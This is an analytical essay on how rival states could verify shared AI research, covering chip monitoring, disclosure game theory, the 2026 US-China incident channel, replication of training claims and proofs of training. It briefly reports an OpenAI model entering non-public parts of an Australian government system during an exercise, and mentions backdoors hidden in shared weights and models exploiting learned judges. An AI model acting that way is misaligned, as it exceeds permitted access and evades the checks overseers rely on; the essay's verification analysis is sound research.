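All of this assumes strong political will. MIRI believes that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. A government that shared this fear might well admit foreign inspectors to its data centres, but one that had only promised to share some research might not. Koopmanschap and Barten note that under a treaty to halt AI development, inspectors who cannot tell what a chip is doing could, as a last resort, have it switched off. B lacks this fallback, because A agreed to share its research expecting to continue it and is unlikely to accept a shutdown.

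### What was working by late 2026

Inspections, whistleblower programmes and intelligence agencies have long histories in other fields. The technical methods are much less mature, and checking the location of chips is the closest to everyday use. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in late 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said it would require cloud companies outside the United States to run its location-checking tool and accept visits to their sites. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) adds that Nvidia had given no start date, and that researchers at Georgetown University put the accuracy of such methods at about 20 miles at best, which is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in but not the building. The checks are meant to stop smuggling,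 and an American company controls them, so a rival state would hardly accept them as neutral.

Sensors have done well in the laboratory. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and taught a program what permitted work looked like. The program then detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among that work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if it were typical, A's 920,000 declared chips would set off about 100,000 false alarms an hour. The program can also fail without warning if the operator corrupts the recordings of permitted work it learns from.

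This result is also hard to apply to shared knowledge. Kimpson tested whether a sensor could tell training from other uses of a chip. Under a knowledge-sharing agreement, A is free to train models, and B wants to know whether a particular experiment was the one A declared. Two experiments on the same kind of model might draw almost the same current, which would make them hard for a sensor to tell apart.

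*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for recording everything that enters and leaves a data centre. The device, which is still a design, would turn the traffic into short codes that reveal nothing about its contents but would expose any later change to A's records. B could then pick records at random and have them checked in a secure facility. If A had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one misreported record. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would stop A from getting the results of a hidden experiment out through the monitored cables, but not from running the experiment.

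Security features inside the chips are probably the furthest from being reliable enough. Some chips already have confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed test without showing each other their data. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could break the current versions. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The experts the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted disagreed about whether hardware of this kind could ever satisfy rival states. The most optimistic thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

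## The view that states should begin on trust, and what trust can bear

B could not tell from a list of topics or a count of chips that sixty small reports are missing, and the hardware that might reveal more may never satisfy rival states. Some writers on American-Chinese relations would therefore have the two states begin without waiting for verification, starting with exchanges in which each gives up little and then judging each other by their conduct.

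### Why unchecked exchange may still be worth having

An incomplete exchange is worth having when each item is useful by itself, but it is risky when the recipient draws a conclusion from the whole set. Suppose A knows thirty tricks that get AI models to help with a cyberattack, all of which also work on B's models, and tells B about twelve. B can test each one and repair twelve weaknesses, and those repairs work just as well without the other eighteen. B can use the twelve safely as long as it does not assume there are no others. The sixty missing reports in the earlier example did harm because they recorded failures, and B was using the other 200 to work out how often a technique succeeds.

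Shared dangers also give A a reason to be honest. Bucknall and colleagues list several reasons for rivals to cooperate on strategic technology, including risks that no state can manage alone and misunderstandings that could lead to war. AI may create both at once. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese experts describe a scenario in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network, leaving one government minutes to decide whether the other has attacked. If A's system had done this by accident, A would badly want B to know.

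B should still be careful, because a state that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident. An early warning is some evidence of good faith, since an attacker has little reason to warn B before the damage shows, when B could still prevent it. An explanation that arrives after B has found the intruder is much weaker evidence.

Some subjects are unsuited to this kind of exchange. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks: the work may advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give someone an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Safety research can carry these risks too. Training a model on human ratings of its answers began partly as a safety technique, but it also makes models perform better. Tests of whether a model could help build a biological weapon involve knowledge that governments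 keep secret for other reasons. Bucknall and colleagues judge that shared protocols and research on verification itself may be particularly suitable for rivals.

The view that states should start on trust is easier to defend if they first share knowledge about verification, because that knowledge could reduce how much trust they need later. One precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. According to Bucknall and colleagues, such work helped advance arms control agreements.

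Another argument is that the United States and China need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, make it in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, a commentary on the September 2026 summit between the two countries' presidents. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* draws on the talks about safety at sea that the two countries' armed forces have held since 1998. It concludes that dialogues between the rivals can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends a working group that begins with low-cost information sharing and builds up to technical cooperation.

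But B can base its trust only on conduct it can observe. Suppose A sends forty accurate warnings over four years. A would do this if it shared everything, but also if it shared only what it could without harm to itself and withheld the rest. The warnings are therefore good evidence that A doesn't invent things, but almost no evidence that it doesn't withhold things. Officials who have dealt pleasantly with their counterparts for four years will probably still feel that the warnings are evidence of both.

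Some people who want no treaty at all also support unverified exchange. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks and crisis channels but opposes enforceable limits on AI, on the grounds that they could let other countries catch up with the United States. If A has promised nothing definite, B doesn't have to check for a breach, but it also has no grounds for complaint when A stays silent.

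### Locks for nuclear weapons

American help with nuclear safety is the usual evidence that rivals can share knowledge on trust. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) examines when the United States helped other nuclear powers prevent accidental or unauthorised detonations, and when it did not. One case is the permissive action link, a coded lock that the United States described to the Soviet Union in the 1960s.

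The Soviet Union had to take little on trust. The Americans passed on an idea and a simple design, and Soviet engineers could judge for themselves whether a coded lock was a good one and build their own. They did not have to put any American component inside a Soviet weapon. If the Americans had left something out, the Soviet lock would have been worse, but not dangerous.

By the time the United States considered helping Pakistan, around the turn of the century, the locks had become far more complicated. Modern ones are part of the weapon's internal design, so a short explanation was no longer enough. Pakistan feared a hidden means of control, and the United States worried that explaining advanced locks would reveal too much about advanced warheads. The United States instead gave Pakistan helicopters, night-vision equipment, radiation detectors and training, all of which could stay outside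 the weapons.

Ding's explanation is based on how complex the technology is. Experts can share a simple device by describing it, but a complex one depends on tacit knowledge, so specialists from both countries have to work together long enough to learn what they can say without giving away secrets. American and Russian weapons scientists did this after the Cold War, when they cooperated on safety and security methods much more demanding than the locks of the 1960s. This supports the argument from habit, but Russia was then short of money and on fairly good terms with Washington, which may have mattered as much as the scientists knowing each other.

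For AI, the cases suggest that B should ask for explanations rather than finished products. If A describes a method for detecting when a model recognises a test, B can write its own version without having to trust A's code. If A hands over a trained model that does the detecting, B is closer to Pakistan's position, since a model can contain hidden functions that only its maker knows how to trigger.

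### The American-Chinese channel of 2026

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, began an experiment of this kind in September 2026. Their governments had previously held only one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Brookings calls that meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. More than two years then passed without another official conversation. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, describes this gap as remarkable given the pace of AI development.

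On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Lonergan (2026) recounts in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the American side proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. President Trump and President Xi took up the proposal at their summit in Washington a few days later, and agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, wherever the Chinese State Council writes "AI".

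The statements leave out nearly everything B would need to judge whether A was keeping its word. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted the day after the announcement that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that Bessent described the channel as one the countries were still establishing. The public documents did not specify who would staff it, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The governments had also not announced a separate date for the November dialogue.

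In June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI disclosed this and reported no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Washington might reasonably have called the event a serious AI incident, since an American model had entered a foreign government's system without permission. They might equally have called it a minor mishap at a private company. Because the published terms don't define a serious incident, China could not have accused them of a breach for staying silent.

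When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed, according to Bessent, that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions no means of checking this. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. It would be very hard to verify, because a command that a person approved can look the same from outside as one that a machine issued.

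Lonergan says that the dialogue and the channel come with no enforcement or verification mechanisms. Lonergan doesn't regard this as a failure, and classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and lower the risk of war by mistake. A channel that somebody answers is already an achievement by that standard, though so far it does very little to show that the knowledge states share is complete. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless both sides have agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up.

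### How states have reported disease

In public health, states have reported hazards to one another for much longer, under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations. Until 2007 the regulations required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS, a new and often fatal lung infection, began to spread in southern China in November 2002. China had no duty under the regulations to report it, and the WHO received its first official report in February 2003.

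The revised regulations replaced the list with four questions that officials ask about an event: whether its effects on health are serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread abroad, and whether other countries might well restrict travel or trade because of it. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. An AI incident channel could copy this test almost directly, which would give it the threshold that the American-Chinese channel lacks. The WHO may also act on news reports and other unofficial sources, and can require a government to respond to them.

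Even so, reporting has been patchy. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health authority. The WHO asked the government for information the next day and got an answer on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the new coronavirus by early January, but the first full sequence did not become public until 11 January. The authorities were slow to share the details that other countries most needed, which is harder to call a breach than hiding the outbreak altogether.

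South African scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, within days of identifying it, as the International Health Regulations require. Britain, the United States and the European Union promptly restricted travel from southern Africa in response. The regulations don't penalize a government for staying silent, so a health minister deciding whether to report has to weigh the certain loss of trade against mild embarrassment later.

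Disease is probably an easier case than AI. Other states eventually find out about an epidemic, because sick people cross borders and foreign doctors examine them. But if A's researchers find in the laboratory that a model can disable a common safeguard, there may be no victims and nothing for B to notice, at least until someone else makes the same discovery.

### What B can infer from silence

Economists have shown that B can sometimes learn from A's silence. Suppose A has a finding about how safe its models are, on a scale from 0 (alarming) to 100 (reassuring), with every value equally likely. A wants B to think well of its models. It can show B the finding or say nothing, but it cannot fake one. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out in 1981 what happens if B knows that A has a finding.

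If B took silence to mean an average finding of 50, A would disclose any finding above 50. Silence would then mean a finding between 0 and 50, so B would lower its estimate to 25. But then A would also disclose a 30 or a 40, and B would lower its estimate to 12.5. This process stops only at 0. A therefore discloses every finding except possibly the worst, and B takes silence to mean the worst.

If this were true of shared AI knowledge, B would hardly need inspectors, because suspicion would be enough. But the argument fails if A might have nothing to show, as Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that A never ran the test and so has no finding. If A did run it and got an alarming result, it can stay silent, and B can't tell which of the two happened.

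Let *t* be the finding at which A is indifferent between speaking and staying silent. When A says nothing, B has to average two possibilities. A may have no finding, in which case B's best guess is 50. Or A may have a finding below *t*, which is *t*/2 on average. Weighting each by its probability, B's estimate is

(0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × *t*/100 × *t*/2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × *t*/100).

When A is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, this estimate must equal *t*, since B's opinion is the same either way. This gives *t*² + 200*t* − 10,000 = 0, so *t* is about 41. A would therefore disclose a finding of 60 but withhold a finding of 10, and B would respond to the silence by rating A's models at about 41.

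How much A conceals depends on how likely it is to have nothing. If *q* is the probability that it has no finding, the threshold becomes 100√*q* / (1 + √*q*):

| Chance that A has no finding | A stays silent below | Chance that a silent A is hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 41 | 29 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 24 | 68 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 9 | 90 per cent |

I would not put weight on the exact figures, which depend on an invented scale.

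 The direction is more general. A discloses more of its own accord as B becomes surer that A has something to disclose.

Even very limited checks are therefore useful to B. Suppose B can confirm from a register or a chip log that A ran a certain experiment, but learns nothing about the result. Then *q* falls, and if A stays silent it looks as if it is hiding something, so A has a reason to publish results it would otherwise have withheld. A little checking makes voluntary disclosure much more complete, so trust and verification are less opposed than they seem. The American drug regulator knows which trials took place, which gives it this advantage over a doctor who reads only journals.

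Unknown hazards are the worst case, because B has no idea what A might have discovered and A can always plausibly say "we found nothing". As *q* approaches 100 per cent, the threshold approaches 50, and A can withhold every finding that is worse than average.

### Why the leaders may warn least

Grossman, Milgrom and Dye assumed that A loses only B's good opinion when it reveals a danger. In an AI race, A may lose more. Haotian Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous ability in its own system. If it publishes a warning, others can protect themselves, for instance by repairing vulnerable software, and this lowers the risk of an accident that would hurt the laboratory too. But because dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects, a rival may infer from the warning that the laboratory is ahead and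 speed up its own research. A laboratory that really is ahead has more to lose from this.

Some invented numbers show how the model works. Suppose that:

- 60 per cent of dangerous findings come from advanced laboratories.
- Speeding up pays for the rival only if the chance that the laboratory is advanced is at least 50 per cent.
- A warning is worth 8 to the laboratory that gives it, and preparing one costs anything from 0 to 40, with every value equally likely.
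- If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 12 and a less advanced one loses 6.

If the rival ignored every warning, both kinds of laboratory would warn whenever the cost was below 8. Then 60 per cent of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would do better to speed up. If it always sped up, an advanced laboratory would never warn, because it would lose 12 to gain 8. All the warnings would then come from less advanced laboratories, and the rival would do better to ignore them. In the only stable outcome, the rival speeds up after one warning in three. An advanced laboratory then expects to lose 4 of the 8 it gains, so it warns if the cost is below 4, which happens 10 per cent of the time. A less advanced one expects to lose 2, so it warns if the cost is below 6, which happens 15 per cent of the time.

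Out of 1,000 dangerous findings, then, 600 belong to advanced laboratories, which report 60 of them. The other 400 belong to less advanced laboratories, which also report 60. All 120 reports are authentic, so anyone who checked them would find nothing wrong. But the advanced laboratories are withholding 540 findings, and their findings presumably tell others the most about what is coming.

Paying laboratories to report is an obvious remedy, but Ding finds that it has a cost. If a subsidy doubles the value of a warning in this example to 16, the outcome changes as follows:

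| | Warning worth 8 | Warning worth 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Less advanced laboratories that warn | 15 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Warnings that make the rival speed up | 33 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Dangerous findings that lead to a speed-up | 4 per cent | 16 per cent |

Twice as many warnings appear, but the race speeds up four times as often. The mix of laboratories behind the warnings does not change, so an official who looked only at the published warnings would think the programme was successful.

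One of Ding's results favours starting on trust. If a laboratory's only reward for warning others is a lower risk of a shared accident, it will volunteer a warning only when doing so reduces that risk overall, even after allowing for the faster race. B can therefore welcome the warnings A volunteers for this reason, though it learns nothing about the warnings A withholds.

Ding wrote about companies, and confidential warnings would help less between states. In the model, adding a confidential channel beside the public one can sharply reduce how often a public warning spurs the rival on. Between Washington and Beijing, however, the government receiving the confidential message is the rival, so confidentiality cannot keep the news from it. If A's lead were too large to close, news of it would discourage B, and A would have more reason to speak. It is uncertain whether real rivals respond as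 the model supposes. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, but notes that public records cannot show whether any safety warning has changed a competitor's schedule.

### Repeated dealings and penalties

Defenders of trust can reply that all these models describe a single decision, but states deal with each other for decades. If B catches A withholding something, B can stop sharing, and A loses everything B would have shared from then on.

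Suppose the exchange is worth *v* to A each year, and that A values each year's benefit at a fraction *δ* of the previous year's, partly because the arrangement might collapse anyway. Let *d* be the chance that B finds out about a withheld report, and *F* any further penalty, such as a loss of access to B's chips. Withholding the report does not pay if what A gains from it is less than

*d* × (*F* + *δv* / (1 − *δ*)).

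With *v* = 10, *δ* = 0.9 and no further penalty, A's future benefits are worth 90. If B discovers one omission in five, A will share anything it would gain less than 18 by hiding, which includes a good deal of ordinary research. If B discovers only one omission in fifty, this threshold falls to 1.8, and a penalty of 100 raises it only to 3.8. A loses the future benefits and incurs the penalty only if B discovers the omission, so repeated dealings cannot replace detection.

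It seems better for B to punish only omissions it can document than to punish silence itself. If B suspended the exchange whenever A reported no hazards for a year, it wouldn't need to detect omissions, but it would sometimes punish an honest A that had nothing to report. A dishonest A could avoid the penalty by sending trivial warnings, and B would have to read them all. It also seems better to make the suspension temporary, so that a mistaken accusation doesn't end the arrangement. B should penalize A for concealing a hazard and never for having one, which is the lesson of the travel bans on southern Africa.

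The reply also depends on both sides expecting a long future together. Lonergan quotes Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins". A government that believed this, and thought the contest would be over in a few years, would care much less about losing B's cooperation later. If *δ* falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the future exchange is worth 10 to A instead of 90. With one omission in five discovered, A will then withhold a report whenever it gains more than 2 by doing so.

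## Can a receiving state find false knowledge by testing it?

The economic models of voluntary disclosure assume that A can stay silent about a finding but cannot fake one. That assumption is safe only if B can expose a fake by testing it. In 1960, China's bomb designers had to work out whether a figure from their Soviet advisers was wrong, because it disagreed with their own calculations.

### The nine calculations

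The Soviet Union agreed in 1957 to help China build nuclear weapons, but it limited what its specialists could say. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), a history based partly on Chinese and Russian archives, reports that each specialist could lecture only on their own part of a 1951 design. Moscow also promised a teaching model of a bomb but never sent it.

The Chinese theorists had even less to work from. Wu, Wang and He (2025), in *Zhou Guangzhao and China’s endeavor for nuclear weapons science and technology*, write that Soviet advisers described a model bomb to the leaders of the responsible ministry and gave them a few figures orally, but supplied no equations or methods of calculation. Deng Jiaxian led the theoretical work with a team of recent graduates. Their superiors told them to calculate the Soviet model first and initially treated the Soviet figures as correct,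 reasoning that if the team's answers matched, its methods must be sound.

The first calculation began in April 1960 and took a month. One result was far from the Soviet figure. The team suspected that it had divided the problem too coarsely, so it refined the calculation, but got the same outcome. More specialists arrived from around the country and tried other methods. After nine calculations, the team's results agreed with one another but still differed from the Soviet figure.

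The nine calculations agreed, but they could all have contained the same mistake. Peng Huanwu, the physicist who supervised the work, insisted that the team find the cause of the discrepancy before going on. Zhou Guangzhao, a theoretical physicist who joined in May 1961, checked all nine calculations on a hand-operated calculator and found no errors. He then used the principle of maximum work, which limits how much work a physical system can do, to argue that the Soviet figure was impossible. His argument ended a dispute that had lasted more than nine months, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

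The team had found a false figure without the sender's help, which is encouraging for B, though it took most of a year to rule out one number. Zhou's argument also didn't establish how the number came to be wrong. An adviser might have lied or misremembered, or someone might have written it down incorrectly. The designers didn't have to find out, because they only needed to know which figure to use, but a state that wants to accuse another of breaking a treaty does need to know how the error happened.

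Zhou could rule out the figure because physics has general laws that every correct answer must obey. AI research has few such laws, and B has no known principle for ruling out a reported training method, so it usually has to try the method.

### Testing a training method

Suppose one of A's 200 reports claims that a change to training raises a model's score on an honesty test from 60 to 62 out of 100. B should first write down the claim and what result would count against it. This matters even more if B uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, note that an agent told only to replicate a paper does not reliably check whether its evidence supports the paper's claims. Their procedure makes the agent record each claim as a target before it starts.

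B then trains two small models, one with the new method and one with an ordinary method. B gives both the same data and the same amount of compute, and puts equal effort into choosing good settings for each. Without the ordinary model, B could not tell whether a good score came from the method or from good data. If B neglected the ordinary model's settings, almost any new method would look like an improvement.

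One pair of models is not enough. Training involves random choices, so two runs of the same program with different seeds give slightly different scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between one run with the method and one without it has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. Chance alone could easily produce the claimed gain of 2, or hide it. For a standard deviation *σ* and a true gain *g*, the number of runs B needs on each side is about

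*n* = 15.7 × *σ*² / *g*².

In this example, B needs nine runs with the method and nine without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain if it is real, with a 5 per cent chance of seeing a difference where there is none. For a gain of 1 point, it would need 36 of each.

The last step is to check whether the method still helps in larger models. Suppose it adds 4 points to a model with 100 million parameters (its adjustable numbers), 3 points at 300 million and 2 points at 900 million. If the gain keeps shrinking by a point each time the model triples in size, it will reach zero at about 8 billion parameters, and the leading models are much larger. B can't be sure the trend will continue, but checking takes a lot of computation. If B increases the training data in proportion to the model, each tripling makes a run take about nine times as much computation. One run at 8 billion parameters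 then takes about 6,600 times as much as one at 100 million.

Small tests, by contrast, are cheap. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines how much reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for good answers, adds to ordinary training on examples. The full run cost $5.44 on one rented chip. The code, settings and seeds are in a public archive, so anyone can repeat it in about five and a half hours, and nine repetitions would cost less than $50.

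A could exploit this difference in cost by inventing a gain and claiming that it appears only in very large models. It could also falsely report that a promising method had failed. B would have little reason to spend money testing a reported dead end, and if it did test the method without success, that would seem to confirm the report. Invented failures may therefore be the lies B is least likely to detect. This is a problem for B because honest accounts of failure are among the most valuable things A could share.

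### How much a failed replication proves

In the summer of 2026, ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited the public to use coding agents to test papers accepted by ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and offered the first 750 applicants $20 of computing credit each. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants in the challenge examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one confirmed claim in 51 per cent of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23 per cent. For 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results.

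Some of the errors the agents found were real, such as a flawed theorem and a program that did not calculate what the paper's equations described. Human reviewers found that some supposed refutations were wrong, and many tests were inconclusive because the materials were incomplete or the test was too small. Presumably very few of the papers' authors had made anything up, so B should expect many failures even from an honest A.

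Suppose that A invented 10 of its 200 reports, and that 95 per cent of invented results fail when B tests them. Suppose also that a quarter of the honest ones fail, because the report omitted a detail, B made a mistake, or A's original result was a fluke. On average B would then see:

| | Test fails | Test succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 invented reports | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 190 honest reports | 47.5 | 142.5 |

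Only about one in six of the 57 reports that fail is invented, compared with fewer than one in 200 of the 143 that succeed. A successful test is therefore strong evidence that a report is genuine, but a failed test is weak evidence of fraud. B could not identify the ten invented reports just by repeating all 200 experiments.

B can do better by asking A to help. Suppose A's engineers joined B's team to retry the 57 failures, and together they reproduced four in five of the honest reports but none of the invented ones. That would leave 19 failures, about half of them inventions, which B could then compare with A's logs. A refusal to help would be some evidence of invention, though A might refuse because its engineers know other secrets.

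### The case of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems in steps before it answers. DeepSeek also released the model's weights and a paper on its training. Rivals wanted to know whether the paper's account was true.

According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the DeepSeek-R1 paper named the starting model, DeepSeek-V3, and the reinforcement learning algorithm, and explained that fixed rules rewarded correct answers and the right format. DeepSeek had avoided using a second neural network as the judge because the model might learn to exploit it. The paper also described a four-stage training process and two failed attempts. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists what the paper left out, chiefly the training data and the detailed settings. The missing data included 800,000 examples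 that DeepSeek had used to teach smaller models to reason like R1.

Several outside teams built substitutes for those examples and trained their own models. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, DeepSeek's small 32-billion-parameter model had scored 72.6 per cent. Two outside models of the same size, Light-R1 and AM, scored 73.0 and 72.7. This confirms that a small model can learn to reason from R1's worked solutions, but it is much weaker evidence about how R1 learned, because the outside teams had mostly used R1 to write the solutions. Good scores can also come from test questions that leaked into the training data. Only two of the projects that Zhang and colleagues reviewed explicitly reported properly checking for such leaks, and one of them found parts of another popular mathematics test in several public datasets.

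In March 2025, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University repeated the reinforcement learning itself. Its first attempt scored 30 on AIME, where DeepSeek had reported 47 for a model of the same size. The team suspected that the R1 paper had omitted important details. It then worked out several improvements and reached 50. DeepSeek's central claim was right, but its published account was not enough to reproduce the result. A receiving state that had stopped at 30 might well have concluded that the claim was false.

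*Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper in September 2025, after outside experts reviewed it. In response to their questions, DeepSeek added information about the training data and the model's safety. It also put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000 and denied deliberately training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, said he could not be completely certain that this denial was true, but that other teams' results suggested the published method was good enough without those outputs. The review made the account fuller and more precise, but the reviewers had no access to DeepSeek's servers, so they still depended on the company's word for anything that nobody could replicate.

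DeepSeek's best-known figure concerns V3, the starting model. Its December 2024 report gave the training time as 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at $2 an hour. Outsiders can roughly check whether that is possible. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in the stated time, each chip had to run at about a third of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is believable for a competent team.

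The same report said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it as the full cost of developing the model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips. If it had kept that cluster busy for a year, the final run would have used 16 per cent of the time, and the other 84 per cent could have gone on experiments not counted in the $5.576 million. The figure can therefore be accurate and still reveal almost nothing about how much research came before the final run.

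### Proving that a training run took place

Replication can show that a method works, but not that A made a particular model in the way it describes. A could show that with a proof of training. The strictest kind is a zero-knowledge proof. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a way to prove that someone trained a model correctly on a committed dataset without revealing anything more about the model or the dataset. A dataset is committed if the trainer has already published a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the dataset's contents without disclosing them.

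Earlier methods relied on ordinary records. In proof-of-learning, proposed in 2021, the trainer saves copies of the model at intervals and the verifier repeats some of the training between them. Proof-of-training-data followed in 2023. Because models briefly memorize the data they have just seen, a verifier can test whether each saved copy has memorized the right part of the declared data. Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that a model can pass such statistical checks by memorizing all the declared data, even if it also trained on something else.

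Their own method also uses records, but it covers every update to the model. It stores a short fingerprint of the weights and data each time, and links the entries so that a later change to one would show. It then repeats a random sample of the updates. If A slips in *k* false updates and each has a probability *p* of selection, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If 1 per cent of updates are checked, the chance of catching at least one false update is 63 per cent when there are 100 of them and 95 per cent when there are 300. The fingerprints are meant to stop A from concentrating its cheating in a few updates. In tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, the scheme added at most 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to memory use.

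The method is practical at that price, but V3 is more than 300 times larger than the biggest model Liu and Sharma tested. They assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter the disguised program that writes the record, even though it runs on the trainer's own machines. That assumption may be reasonable when the trainer is a university laboratory, but it is much less so when the trainer is a state with a skilled intelligence service. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests capturing the evidence with network taps instead.

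Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this assumption. The trainer converts the calculation into a very large set of equations, commits to all the intermediate values and answers random challenges about them. If the calculation was false, some answer will almost certainly fail. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that checking such a proof takes seconds at most. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, producing a proof of one step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A faster system, *VFT*, needs 17 to 31 seconds a step on two to four chips.

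At three minutes a step, a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps needs a manageable 50 hours of proving on one chip. But if the same thousandfold ratio applied to V3, the proof would take 2.8 billion chip-hours and cost $5.6 billion at DeepSeek's hourly rate. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that proofs for the largest models are achievable, but they accept that no technical means of verifying training exists yet and that regulators rely on what developers report.

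Proving what a finished model can do takes much less computation. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the auditor chooses the type of test, and the trainer commits to the model's weights. The auditor chooses the questions only after that, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit them. The trainer then proves the model's score without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, regardless of how long the model had trained. B could use this to confirm that A has a model as good as it says, but not that the reported method made it that good. The score also can't rule out hidden functions in weights that A shares, which would be the AI counterpart of the controls Pakistan feared.

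Even a perfect proof of training covers only the run that A chose to prove. A could train 27 versions of a model, as Meta did before the Llama 4 release, and supply a perfect proof for only the best one. A proof also doesn't show that the training data are genuine. If A invented a set of human ratings and trained a model on them, the proof would correctly confirm that the model was trained on those ratings.

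### Know-how that never reaches the page

Even honest, complete documents may lack tacit knowledge. The sociologist Harry Collins published the classic study of this problem in 1974. He followed laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser whose design was already in print. None succeeded from written sources alone, and those that did succeed had been in touch with people who already had a working laser. Collins later wrote that the length of certain electrical leads had turned out to matter. Some builders had kept them short only because they were copying a working laser, and could not have mentioned this in a report because they did not know it was important.

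Collins also described a Cold War case in which physicists in Moscow measured how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses. For about twenty years nobody in the West could match their results, until a group in Glasgow did so in the late 1990s after working with the Russians. The measurements had been right, so a state that had treated the failed replications as evidence of fraud would have been mistaken.

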